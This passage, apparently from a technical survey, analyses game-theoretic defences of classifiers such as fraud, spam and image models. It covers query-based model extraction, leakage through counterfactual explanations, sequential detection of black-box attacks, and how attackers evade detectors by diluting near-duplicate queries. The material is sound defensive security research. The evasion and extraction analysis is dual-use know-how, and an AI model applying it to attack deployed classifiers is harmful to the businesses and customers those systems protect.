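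The better abstention rule depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose he knows the threshold and wants the filter to accept a payment just below it. Random abstention stops him only 30% of the time, so with three tries he succeeds 97% of the time. Abstaining near the threshold stops him every time. But if he doesn't know the threshold, he can infer from an abstention under this rule that the threshold is close, which he can't do when abstentions are random. If the abstention zone has sharp edges and he knows its width, he can work out the threshold exactly by finding one edge.

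Gaikwad concludes that no fixed rule in this family is best against both attackers. To copy a classifier with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when abstentions mark a narrow zone around the boundary. With random abstention, the number can be larger by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$ in the worst case, which is about 100 for an error of 1%.

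This factor is doubtful if the attacker can send any query. He can find the fraud threshold by testing the middle of the possible range, discarding the half that the answer rules out, and repeating. Seven answers narrow the range to less than 1% of its original width. With random abstention he repeats any query that gets no answer, so he needs about ten queries instead of seven. Gaikwad accepts this for the single-threshold example but argues that the gap returns for more complicated classifiers. However, the search procedure in the proof for the near-boundary rule also halves the range after each label, and labels are just as useful under random abstention. The proof of the higher figure in effect assumes that the attacker rarely sends the few inputs that matter most, although the model allows him to choose them. The large gap therefore seems to arise only if the attacker can't choose his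 queries freely.

Abstaining near the boundary may also reveal less in practice than the theorem suggests. If the abstention zone is wide and its edges are blurred, an abstention locates the boundary only to within the width of the zone. A defender could therefore vary the width slightly and still stop most attempts by an informed attacker.

Gaikwad also simulated informed attackers who could make up to 50 queries each. They always succeeded when the classifier never abstained or abstained at random on 30% of queries, but never when it abstained near the boundary. However, the abstention zone near the boundary covered 90% of the available inputs, so the comparison didn't hold the share of abstentions fixed. Random abstention on 90% of queries would still have let an attacker succeed 99.5% of the time within 50 queries, so abstaining near the boundary does have an advantage. But few businesses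 could manually review 90% of their payments.

The remaining experiments tested explanations and not abstentions. In one version, the classifier returned only a label. In the other, it also returned a counterfactual, the closest input that would have received the opposite label. A bank might offer something similar to a customer who wants to know what would have changed its decision. Gaikwad trained a copy of the classifier on the answers and measured how often the two disagreed. On a task with 68 features, the results were:

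| Queries | Labels, random queries | Labels, carefully chosen queries | Labels and counterfactuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Across seven tasks, an attacker who used labels from random queries needed roughly 5 to 200 times as many queries to reduce disagreement to 2%.

Even these figures understate the leak. The classifiers in the experiments were linear, so the boundary between their two labels was flat. The shortest line from an input to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so a single exact counterfactual reveals the boundary's position and orientation. An attacker who knows that the classifier is linear could work out the whole boundary from one answer, while the copies in the experiments still made mistakes after hundreds of answers. A limit of 1,000 queries that protects a classifier that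 returns only labels may therefore be far too high for one that also returns explanations.

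## When the number of attacks is unknown

A limit on queries sets only the maximum number of attempts an attacker can make. The attacker may make one attempt or 1,000, and a classifier that would probably withstand a single attempt may be almost certain to fail at least once in 1,000.

### One success in many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $A$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^A$, so the chance of at least one success is

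$$1-(1-p)^A$$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. A better classifier that reduces $p$ to 0.01 lowers the chance for 50 attempts to 39%, but an attacker who can make 500 attempts still has a 99% chance.

The defender usually doesn't know $A$ in advance. A common assumption is that it follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, which describes independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. The number of successes is then also Poisson, with mean $\lambda p$, and the chance of at least one is

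$$1-e^{-\lambda p}$$

With an average of 10 attempts, this gives 39%, almost the same as for exactly 10.

If attempts come in bursts, the average number of attempts isn't enough to calculate the chance of at least one success. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody attacks and a 10% chance that someone makes 100 attempts. The average is still 10, but the chance of at least one success is only about 10%. The expected number of successes is 0.5 in all three cases. The average is therefore enough for a bank that loses the same amount on every altered cheque, but a company that suffers all its damage when the first intruder gets in needs the whole distribution.

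The formulas also hold only if the attempts are independent. If 5% of altered images fool a classifier every time and the rest never do, an attacker who sends one image 50 times still has only a 5% chance of success. He has to send 50 different images to reach 92%. Resending the same image is more useful when the defender draws a new classifier for each input, because an image that fails against one classifier may fool the next.

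### The binomial rule in the CAPTCHA study

Hossain and colleagues used the binomial distribution to define a successful first attack on their CAPTCHA reader. They calculate

$$f(s) = \binom{A}{s}p^s(1-p)^{A-s}$$

and compare it with 50%. In their equation, the attack is successful if $f(s)$ is at most 50%. In the text below it, the attack is successful if $f(s)$ is above 50%.

Neither the equation nor the rule in the text measures whether an attack succeeds, because $f(s)$ is the probability of exactly $s$ successes. With 50 attempts and $p = 0.05$, the most likely number of successes is two, and its probability is only 26%. Every possible result therefore has a probability below 50%, so the attack always succeeds under the equation and never succeeds under the rule in the text, regardless of how many attempts work. With 10 attempts and the same $p$, the probability of no successes is 60%,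 so the rule in the text would count ten failures as a successful attack.

A defender should first decide how many successes would do serious damage, then add up the probabilities of that number and every larger one:

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ successes}) = \sum_{s=m}^{A}\binom{A}{s}p^s(1-p)^{A-s}$$

For 50 attempts at $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least three successes is 46%. For $m = 1$, the sum reduces to the formula at the start.

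The retrained CAPTCHA reader's final accuracy under the fast gradient sign method was 88.5%, so it misread 11.5% of the altered images. If errors are independent, an attacker who tries ten images has a 71% chance of fooling it at least once.

### Spy or spammer?

Repeated attempts also give the defender evidence. In *A Network Security Classification Game* (Bao, Kreidl and Musacchio, 2012), the defender watches a sequence of attacks on a mail server and a file server, then decides whether the attacker is a spammer or a spy. A spammer mostly attacks the mail server but hits the file server with a fixed probability $\theta_0$ each time. A spy wants the files and chooses the probability $\theta_1$ of hitting the file server. A higher $\theta_1$ lets him steal more but makes him look less like a spammer.

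The defender's prior probability of a spy is $b$. Each file-server hit by a spy costs the defender $c$, and treating a spammer as a spy costs $F$. If the defender mistakes a spy for a spammer, the spy keeps attacking forever. The defender discounts costs by a factor $\delta$, slightly below 1, each period, so a missed spy costs $c\theta_1/(1-\delta)$ in total.

In the first version of the game, the defender commits in advance to watching $N$ attacks. Suppose $z$ of them hit the file server. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this sequence if the attacker is a spy, divided by its probability if he is a spammer:

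$$L = \left(\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_0}\right)^{N-z}$$

The defender should choose the label with the lower expected cost. Calling the attacker a spammer risks missing a spy, and calling him a spy risks a false alarm. The first risk is larger when

$$L > \frac{(1-b)\,F}{b\,c\,\theta_1/(1-\delta)}$$

This is a likelihood-ratio test. Since $L$ rises with every file-server hit, the defender only has to count the hits and compare the total with a threshold.

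Suppose spammers hit the file server 10% of the time and the defender expects a spy to hit it 50% of the time. Let $b = 0.1$, $F = 10$, $c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.99$. The defender then loses 50 for each missed spy, and the right-hand side is $0.9 \times 10/(0.1 \times 50) = 1.8$. $L$ is about 0.2 after two hits in ten attacks and about 2.0 after three, so the defender should call anyone with three or more hits a spy. The defender would then mistake 7% of spammers for spies and miss 5.5% of spies. If spies were a tenth as common, the threshold would rise to five hits.

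These error rates hold only if the spy attacks at the rate the defender expects. Bao and colleagues searched numerically for a pure equilibrium, which is an attack rate the spy would still choose when the defender expects it and uses the best test for it. They found none in two of their three main examples.

In one of these examples, only 1% of attackers are spies. If the defender expects a cautious spy, it decides that watching isn't worthwhile and calls everyone a spammer, so the spy hits the file server every time. If the defender expects the spy to hit the file server in about 37.5% of attacks, it watches 17 attacks and, by the paper's formula, calls anyone with six or more file-server hits a spy. The spy would then earn about 16 before the defender acts by hitting the file server every time, but about 20 by cutting the rate to about 27%, because the defender then misses the spy about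 70% of the time. The spy's best rate jumps from 100% to about 27% and never matches the rate the defender expects.

A game with no pure equilibrium may still have a mixed one. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) studies a related fixed-window game in which the spy chooses the number of file-server hits and the defender chooses the threshold. The spy wants to stay just below the threshold and the defender wants to set it at exactly the spy's number of hits, so both have to randomize. In equilibrium, the defender draws the threshold uniformly from a set that includes very large numbers, and the spy copies part of the spammer's distribution, for the same reasons as in the earlier example of attackers who access a server.

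### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A fixed window can waste observations. If the first four attacks all hit the file server, the defender may not need to see the next thirteen. In the second version of Bao and colleagues' game, the defender decides after every attack whether to call the attacker a spy or a spammer, or to keep watching.

For a fixed $\theta_1$, the defender's best policy is a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald described in a 1947 book. The defender updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each attack and stops when the belief leaves a fixed range. Since the updated odds of a spy are the prior odds multiplied by $L$, this is the same as stopping when $L$ leaves a fixed range.

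In Wald's basic test, the range depends on the error rates that the defender can accept. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the chance of missing an attacker. If the test raises an alarm when $L$ reaches an upper limit $H$, every sequence that ends in an alarm is at least $H$ times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. Adding up all these sequences gives $1-\beta \ge H\alpha$. The same argument works for the lower limit, with the roles reversed. The usual choice treats both inequalities as equalities:

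$$\text{raise an alarm when } L \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{clear the user when } L \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

A defender can use the same test to look for a black-box attack in a stream of queries. An attacker who adjusts one image over and over sends many near-duplicates. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), existing detectors recognize these by comparing hashes (short codes computed from the images) or measuring the distance between simplified versions of the images.

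Suppose near-duplicates make up 60% of an attacker's queries and 10% of an ordinary user's. Each near-duplicate then multiplies $L$ by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and every other query multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the upper limit is 950 and the lower one is about 0.05. Four near-duplicates in a row raise the alarm because they bring $L$ to 1,296, whereas three bring it only to 216. Four queries in a row that are not near-duplicates bring $L$ below the lower limit and clear the user.

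On average, the test takes about ten queries to decide about an attacker and about six to decide about an ordinary user. Because $L$ usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it, the actual error rates are lower than the targets. The test misses about 4% of attackers and wrongly flags about one ordinary user in 2,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the queries are independent once we know who is sending them. An ordinary customer whose cheque photos keep coming out blurred may send four near-duplicates in a row, even if near-duplicates make up only 10% of the bank's honest traffic. False alarms could therefore be much more common than one in 2,000.

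### What an attacker gains by slowing down

An attacker who knows about the test can mix more unrelated queries into his traffic. Suppose he needs 300 near-duplicate queries to find an alteration worth £1,000 to him, and each query costs him 20p. The defender runs the test once on each account and leaves cleared accounts alone. The attacker's average profit below excludes the cost of the few queries he makes before an alarm.

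| Share of near-duplicates | Queries needed | Cost | Chance of an alarm | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 500 | £100 | 96% | £35 |
| 40% | 750 | £150 | 66% | £286 |
| 30% | 1,000 | £200 | 26% | £590 |
| 20% | 1,500 | £300 | 3% | £680 |
| 10% | 3,000 | £600 | 0.05% | £400 |

At 20%, he pays three times as much for his queries and makes almost twenty times the profit. If he slowed down further, the extra cost would outweigh the small reduction in risk. The defender's test still catches 96% of attackers who behave the way it was designed to detect, but attackers have no reason to behave that way.

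The defender could design a new test for an attacker whose near-duplicate share is 20%. A near-duplicate is then only twice as likely from an attacker as from an ordinary user, so it takes ten in a row to raise the alarm. The new test also catches an attacker who stays at 60%, after about 20 queries instead of ten, but it takes more than 80 queries to clear an ordinary user. The attacker can lower his share again, to about 13%, and still make roughly £500. Because each test changes the attacker's best rate, the defender has to compare tests by how well they work after he adjusts.

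The defender could instead keep the first test and restart it whenever it clears someone. An attacker at 20% would then face about 140 tests in his 1,500 queries, and at least one would almost certainly raise an alarm. But the formula from the start of the section also applies to false alarms. An ordinary user who makes 6,000 queries goes through about 1,000 tests. Even if only one test in 2,000 wrongly raises an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

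In Bao and colleagues' stopping game, the two sides' adjustments often converge. In the example where 1% of attackers are spies, there is an equilibrium in which the spy hits the file server about 24% of the time. The defender calls the attacker a spy when its belief that he is one reaches 77%, and a spammer when that belief falls to 0.7%. When 10% of attackers are spies, the spy's equilibrium rate is about 15%, not far above the spammer's 10%. Bao and colleagues also found an example with no pure equilibrium in this version, but it was harder to find.

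A stable outcome can still be bad for the defender. In the 1% example, two or three mail-server hits at the start are enough for the defender to call someone a spammer. A spy who hits the mail server 76% of the time has a 43% chance of starting with three hits in a row, so at least 43% of spies escape almost immediately. Bao and colleagues compare whether the two games have equilibria, but not how much the defender loses in each. They also assume that the spy attacks at a constant rate, even after the defender has let him go.

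Sometimes the attacker only wants to delay the decision. Pan, Li and Tan (2022) model this as a zero-sum game in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*. The attacker alters the evidence to make a sequential test take as long as possible, while the defender tries to finish quickly. They find strategies for both players that approach an equilibrium in the limit.

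An attacker who slows down may leave other traces. Each query in an adaptive attack depends on the answers to earlier ones, and the 2026 detector also looks for signs of this dependence in the classifier's successive outputs. That could help against an attacker who makes the images look less alike. Attackers have already got past Blacklight, one of the hashing detectors, by changing an image's frequency components.

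### Regret and misleading averages

A defender who plays many rounds can try to learn how often each kind of attack occurs. Researchers usually judge such a defender by its regret, which is the payoff of the best single strategy in hindsight minus the payoff that the defender actually got:

$$R(T) = \max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} U_t(x) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} U_t(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the defender's strategy in round $t$, and $U_t$ gives its payoff against the attackers who appear in that round. A method is "no-regret" if its total regret $R(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. If total regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, playing four times as many rounds halves the average.

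The obvious method is to play whatever would have done best so far. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, show how an attacker can exploit it. In their example, the defender guards one of two targets, and the attacker hits either one target or both. Two of the defender's strategies matter, with these payoffs:

| | Attacker hits one target | Attacker hits both |
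| --- | --- | --- |
| A: always guard target 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| B: guard target 1 a third of the time | 0.58 | 0.50 |

A has the better average record when the attacker has hit both targets in more than 10/13 of the rounds so far. The attacker therefore follows a 13-round cycle, hitting one target in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and both in the other ten. Before each single attack, A has a slightly better record, so the defender plays A and gets −0.25. The single attack gives B the better record, so the defender plays B for three rounds while the attacker hits both targets, until A has the better record again.

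After 13 rounds, the defender has earned 4.5 in total, but would have earned 6.75 by using either strategy throughout. This loss of 2.25 recurs in every cycle, so the average regret never shrinks. Chen and colleagues say that the defender picks the wrong strategy in five rounds of each cycle, but this appears to count only the rounds after which the record favours a different strategy. The defender picks the worse strategy against the attacker's actual move in 12 of the 13 rounds.

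The defender's past averages are accurate, but its choice is predictable. Chen and colleagues construct similar cycles with two types of attacker, and another in which one of two attackers is sometimes absent. In that seven-round cycle, the defender loses 1.5 points because of one absence and three single-target attacks. The number of attackers can therefore mislead the defender just as their intensity can.

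Their remedy is to add a random amount to the past count of each kind of attacker before choosing the best strategy. The random amounts shrink as the record grows, but they stop the attacker from predicting which side of a close comparison the defender will choose. If each round has at most $C$ attackers of $K$ types, and each attacker hits at most $F$ targets, the expected regret is at most

$$4CF\sqrt{K(F+1)\,T}$$

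The number, types and intensities of the attackers can change from round to round, and the attackers can react to earlier play. They may not know the defender's current random draw.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With one attacker per round, one type and up to two targets, it limits the loss over $T$ rounds to about $13.9\sqrt{T}$. The defender misled by the 13-round cycle loses about 0.17 per round, and the guaranteed limit per round falls below that only after about 6,400 rounds. The method may do much better in practice, but in Chen and colleagues' own test on this cycle, a simpler method that ignored changes in intensity did better. They explain that the simpler method happened to settle on B, one of the two best fixed strategies here.

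They also prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ in general. Low regret is a modest goal because it only measures the defender against a single fixed strategy. In the example, a defender who knew each round's intensity in advance could earn 9.25 per cycle, 2.5 more than that fixed strategy. The comparison also holds the attacks fixed, although an adaptive attacker might have responded differently to a different defence.

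### What the defender sees after each round

The random-count method requires the defender to learn each attacker's type and intensity after each round. Chen and colleagues give a second method for a defender who sees only how many attacks hit each target. Each strategy's total payoff depends on the unknown numbers of at most $KF$ kinds of attacker, so the defender can choose a small set of basis strategies and express every other candidate's payoff in terms of theirs. The defender sometimes plays a basis strategy at random to keep the estimates reliable. Regret still grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, provided the attackers' sequence is fixed before play begins.

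In a simulation with two targets, two types and two attackers per round, this method was choosing the best strategy 95% of the time by round 1,000. Its total regret after 10,000 rounds was about 1,000, an average of 0.1 per round. The mixture of attackers changed every 250 rounds, but the same strategy remained best throughout, so the test shows little about how well the method performs when the best strategy changes.

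Both methods assume that the defender knows what every type of attacker wants. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The defender knows neither the attackers' payoffs nor how common each type is, although the type in each round comes from a fixed distribution. If the defender sees only the attackers' actions, no method can guarantee useful results in every such game. When storing each of the attackers' payoffs takes $L$ bits, regret in some games reaches the order of $2^{2L}$. For 32-bit numbers this is $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion.

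The proof uses games in which the defender gets a payoff only from a tiny range of its mixed strategies. Outside that range, the attackers respond in the same way whatever the defender does, so the defender can't use their responses to find the range. A general guarantee therefore requires some assumption about the attackers' payoffs. These games are extreme, though, and the defender may still be able to learn from the attackers' actions in ordinary ones.

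If the defender learns the attacker's type after every round, regret again grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. Bollini and colleagues' method works in stages:

1. Estimate how common each type is, and set aside types that are too rare to study yet.
2. Try different mixed strategies to find where each common type switches from one attack to another.
3. Discard strategies that are clearly worse than the best one found.
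4. Halve the allowed error and repeat.

The difficulty of learning can still grow exponentially with the number of defender moves, and Bollini and colleagues say this is unavoidable even with one type of attacker.

When there are several attackers, it also matters a great deal whether the defender learns their types. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes known payoffs and an unknown but fixed distribution of types. Its bound on regret hardly grows with the number of attackers when the defender sees their types. When the defender sees only actions, the bound is the smaller of two expressions, one of which contains $K^n$ for $n$ attackers with $K$ possible types each. With five types and four attackers, this factor is 625.

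A real defender rarely learns the type of an attacker it failed to notice, and may have to pay to find out. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025) models a defender that places decoy computers in a network to get several simultaneous attackers to reveal what they want. After each stage, the defender updates its beliefs about their types by Bayes' rule and moves the decoys. In the paper's simulations, the attackers' success rate fell to zero within a few rounds. A classifier's defender could do something similar by sending some suspicious inputs to an investigator and including the investigator's wages in the payoffs.

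## Testing the model against attackers it did not assume

Every strategy so far was best against attackers the defender had already listed. Real attackers may use a method that isn't on the list, appear in different proportions than the defender assumed, choose their attacks badly, or be weaker than expected. The defender can test a strategy against each of these cases before deploying it, often with measurements it already has.

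| Check | Failure it detects | What the defender can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave one attack out of the model, then test against it | The strategy works only if the list of attacks is complete | Spread the probabilities more widely, or add classifiers with different weaknesses |
| Vary the prior | A modest error in the prior ruins the result | Set a minimum for the worst case, or collect more evidence about the types |
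| Let the attacker make mistakes or hold wrong beliefs | The strategy needs the attacker to break a tie in the defender's favour | Move away from the tie |
| Weaken the attacker | The defender gives up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody would make | Limit how far simulated attacks can change an input |

### Leaving one attack out

The defender removes one attack from the payoff table, solves the game again, and tests the new strategy against the removed attack. If any classifier was trained on that attack, the defender also has to retrain that classifier without it, or the test will be too easy.

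Qian and colleagues' accuracies for six small image networks are enough to try this. The attacker builds his images on a MobileNet, ShuffleNet or SqueezeNet substitute, and the best mix of networks for all three is about 41.5% accurate against each. If the defender overlooks one substitute and computes the best mix for the other two, the results are:

| Substitute left out | Accuracy guaranteed against the other two | Accuracy against the one left out |
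| --- | --- | --- |
| SqueezeNet | 42.8% | 33.7% |
| MobileNet | 51.8% | 27.1% |
| ShuffleNet | 51.8% | 24.1% |

A defender who overlooked ShuffleNet substitutes would run only the two ShuffleNet networks. They look like the best choice because the one attack they handle badly is missing from the table.

Running all six networks equally often would guarantee 39.6% against the three substitutes, only 2 points below the best mix, and the defender needs no list of attacks to choose equal probabilities. Equal probabilities work badly when one classifier is much weaker than another. If the defender in Fenaux and colleagues' 2026 study used undefended and defended ImageNet models equally often, the OPS attack would cause a 50% error rate, compared with about 36% for the best mix.

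An attack missing from the model can make the defender's forecast wrong, its choice wrong, or both. In the same study, a defender who tested CIFAR-10 models only with undefended surrogates would have expected far too few errors, but would still have been right to choose a defended model. On ImageNet, preparing only for the VNI-FGSM attack would have led to both a wrong forecast and the wrong mix. The gap between forecast and result is worth reporting, along with the loss compared with the strategy for the full list of attacks.

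An attack that the defender already knows may resemble the others on the list. A harder test is to train on old data and test on what attackers did later. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, trained spam filters on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails and tested them separately on eight later years. They did the same with fake and genuine Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories. The share of spam varied from 20.7% to 39.4% between years, so they used a score that treats spam and legitimate mail symmetrically:

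$$P_4=\frac{4\,TP\,TN}{4\,TP\,TN+(TP+TN)(FP+FN)}$$

Here $TP$ counts the spam that the filter blocked, $TN$ the legitimate emails it let through, $FP$ the legitimate emails it blocked, and $FN$ the spam it missed. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that blocks everything scores 0.

An ordinary filter generally got worse over the years on email but not on reviews, perhaps because the writers of fake reviews changed their methods less. Filters trained against a simulated attacker beat the ordinary one in every test year on both data sets. But Benfield and colleagues tried twelve combinations of settings and seem to have picked the best one for each year after seeing that year's results, which a real defender can't do. Each training run also started from the ordinary filter's weights, so even small random changes to those weights would often have produced at least one filter in twelve that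 beat it. A fairer test would be to choose the settings using one year's mail and measure the result on the next year's.

### Varying the prior

Suppose the bank with two defences thinks that attack 1 has a probability of 0.8. As before, A catches 80% of altered cheques under attack 1 and 40% under attack 2, and B catches 50% and 70%. These are the bank's average catch rates if the prior is right and if it is wrong:

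| Share of cheques checked with A | Attack 1 has probability 0.8 | Attack 1 has probability 0.2 | Every attack is attack 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 72% | 48% | 40% |
| Half | 63% | 57% | 55% |
| A third (the minimax mix) | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Using A for every cheque gains 12 points over the minimax mix if the prior is right and loses 20 in the worst case. If the bank considers only these two outcomes possible, using A does better on average only when the bank is more than 20/32, or 62.5%, sure of its prior. A bank that can't accept a catch rate below 55% can use A for half of the cheques, which gains 3 points instead of 12 if the prior is right.

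A defender who plays many rounds can also learn the prior. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, study players who don't know how common each type is and who dislike risk. They separate two sources of risk. Even if the bank knew exactly how common each kind of fraudster was, it wouldn't know which kind had sent the next cheque, and more data can't change that. Its uncertainty about the proportions does shrink as data arrive. Each player chooses the action $a$ that minimizes

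$$\rho^{\text{ep}}\Big(\rho^{\text{al}}\big(\text{loss}(a,\ \text{the others' actions},\ \text{types})\big)\Big)$$

The inner measure $\rho^{\text{al}}$ summarizes the risk from the next draw of types when their proportions are known. The outer measure $\rho^{\text{ep}}$ combines the results for the proportions that the player thinks possible. Either can be an ordinary average or a more cautious measure, such as the average over the worst tenth of cases.

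For example, suppose the bank thinks the probability of attack 1 is either 0.9 or 0.2, and that both are equally likely. A catches 76% of attacks in the first case and 48% in the second, while B catches 52% and 66%. A is better on average, by 62% to 59%, but B is better, by 52% to 48%, if the outer measure counts only the worse half of the possibilities. If the bank then sees three fraudsters in a row use attack 1, it becomes about 99% sure that the probability is 0.9, and A leads by 75% to 52% even on the same worse-half measure.

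Tao and Xu prove that under certain conditions this game has an equilibrium in every round, and that the equilibria approach the one the players would reach if they knew the true proportions. They also bound the remaining gap after a finite number of rounds. The players may start with different priors, but they must know each other's.

Several of the conditions are hard to meet when attackers are trying to beat a classifier. Everyone must learn every player's type after each round. Players must also care only about the current round, which rules out a fraudster who behaves well for a month to mislead the bank. The true proportions must belong to a family of distributions that the players already know, so the result does not cover an attack type missing from the list.

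The existence proof also requires each player's loss to curve upward as the player's own action changes. When a defender mixes a fixed list of classifiers, its expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so the proof doesn't cover a bank deciding how often to use A. It better fits a defender that adjusts a classifier's continuous settings and whose loss includes a penalty for large weights. The paper's numerical example is about companies competing on price.

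### Attackers who make mistakes

Quantal response replaces the attacker's perfect best response with a rule under which better attacks are only more likely:

$$P(\text{attack } j)=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

Here $U_j$ is the attacker's expected payoff from attack $j$, and $\lambda$ measures how reliably he picks the better attack. At $\lambda = 0$ he chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he approaches a perfect best response. Attack $j$ is $e^{\lambda(U_j-U_k)}$ times as likely as attack $k$, so at $\lambda = 0.2$ an attack worth 5 points more is about 2.7 times as likely.

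The fraudster in the earlier example finds attack 2 worth the extra work only if it gets 15 percentage points more of his cheques through. The bank's best commitment was to run A just under 58.3% of the time, so that he would slightly prefer attack 1. A fraudster who makes mistakes will hardly notice such a small difference.

| Bank runs A | Catch rate, perfect best response | Catch rate, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
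| --- | --- | --- |
| Just under 58.3% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| 47.5% | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| 33.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The Stackelberg commitment loses its whole advantage over the minimax mix. The strategy in the middle row is best against this imperfect fraudster, but the bank does about 3 points worse with it if he turns out to be perfect. The bank could try to make attack 1 clearly more attractive, but to make him choose it 95% of the time, the bank would have to run A only about 34% of the time, which is almost the minimax mix.

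Testing the model against attackers it did not assume matters mainly when the attacker has costs or goals of his own. In a zero-sum game, if several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the defender's payoff is the same whichever he chooses. His mistakes also can't reduce a minimax defender's payoff below the guaranteed level.

Two 2026 studies compared such strategies with Stackelberg ones for placing decoys and sensors in computer networks. Nobody has shown that the gains carry over to classifiers.

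In the main game of *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a defender places a decoy at random in a network of 16 nodes and the attacker picks one node to attack. Some nodes are copies of others, so the attacker often has several equally good targets. The Stackelberg calculation assumes that the attacker picks whichever of five tied targets is best for the defender, which gives the defender a payoff of −76.92. Against quantal attackers, who split their attacks among the five, the defender gets between −77.41 and −77.45.

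Rahman and colleagues then computed strategies for six assumed values of $\lambda$ and tested each against six true values. The quantal strategy beat the Stackelberg one in all 36 combinations, by 0.03 to 0.49 points. It also won all 108 comparisons on three other versions of the game. In a version with an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, the nine tied targets differed greatly in value to the defender, and the Stackelberg strategy earned about −80 instead of the expected −63.

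They also report gains of 46% to 175%, but these come from 25 settings outside the main game, each with its own payoff scale. In the main game, the largest gain is about 0.6% of the payoff. Adding the same amount to every payoff would change the larger percentages without changing anyone's best strategy, so they are a poor measure of how much a defender gains.

The value of $\lambda$ also depends on the units of the payoffs. Rahman and colleagues note that experiments with people typically give values between 0.5 and 2. Payoffs in their game can differ by tens of points, and at $\lambda = 2$ an attacker is more than seven times as likely to choose a target as one worth 1 point less. Most of their attackers therefore make few mistakes except between nearly tied targets. A defender can't use a value of $\lambda$ from another study unless the payoffs are on the same scale.

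A different test held the strategy for $\lambda = 2$ fixed against 18 attackers, many of whom did not follow the quantal formula. This strategy did better than the Stackelberg strategy against 12 of them, about equally well against two, and worse against four, by 0.12 to 0.24 points. Those four usually or always chose a single best target. The largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who broke near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most.

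A defender who is unsure of $\lambda$ can average over several values or prepare for the worst of them. In the main game, both approaches gave essentially the same strategy, with an average payoff of −77.22 and a worst payoff of −77.37. The worst-case calculation did not quite find the best strategy by its own measure, since the strategy for $\lambda = 2$ alone had a slightly better worst payoff, −77.36. Rahman and colleagues used a smoothed minimum, which behaves much like an average when the results are this close together, so the agreement between the two approaches doesn't prove that the prior over $\lambda$ is unimportant.

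### Attackers with wrong beliefs

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models a rational attacker who may be wrong about the defence. The intruder moves through a network toward a valuable machine and avoids places where he expects a sensor. The defender assumes a probability distribution over the intruder's beliefs, draws many samples from it, and works out the intruder's best route for each. The defender then picks the sensor positions that minimise the intruder's average chance of success. By their formula, 738 samples are enough to estimate this average for one set of positions to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

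Kouam and Rass illustrate the method with a network of six nodes and one sensor. An intruder succeeds 80% of the time on either of two short routes, through B and C, if that route is unguarded, and 35% of the time on a long route. An intruder who sees the sensor takes an open short route and succeeds 80% of the time. Kouam and Rass give an average of 60% for the belief-based strategy.

The 60% seems to be an average over the four possible sensor positions when the intruder goes through B. He fails if the sensor is at B and otherwise succeeds 80% of the time. A defender who knew that he would go through B would put the sensor there and stop him every time. In the example, the intruder also goes through B when he thinks B is slightly more likely to have the sensor, although he should then prefer C.

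Kouam and Rass prove that the belief-based strategy never does worse on average than the Stackelberg one, provided the intruder's beliefs follow the assumed distribution. They suggest the defender can bring this about by leaking selected information. But in this example, if the defender can keep the sensor's position secret, it is safer to choose B or C with equal probability, which limits the intruder to 40% whatever he believes. Kouam and Rass exclude random placement because they consider it hard to use in practice.

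### Attackers who are too strong

A defender who prepares for an unrealistically powerful attacker will give up accuracy for nothing. Brückner and Scheffer's worst-case spam filter, for instance, usually lost to one that allowed for the spammer's costs. Benfield and colleagues therefore limit how much the simulated attacker can change each message:

$$\min_w\ \max_{X\in S(w)} F(w,X), \qquad S(w)=\arg\min_X\big\{f(w,X):\ \text{sim}(X_i,X_i^0)\ge\delta \text{ for every } i\big\}$$

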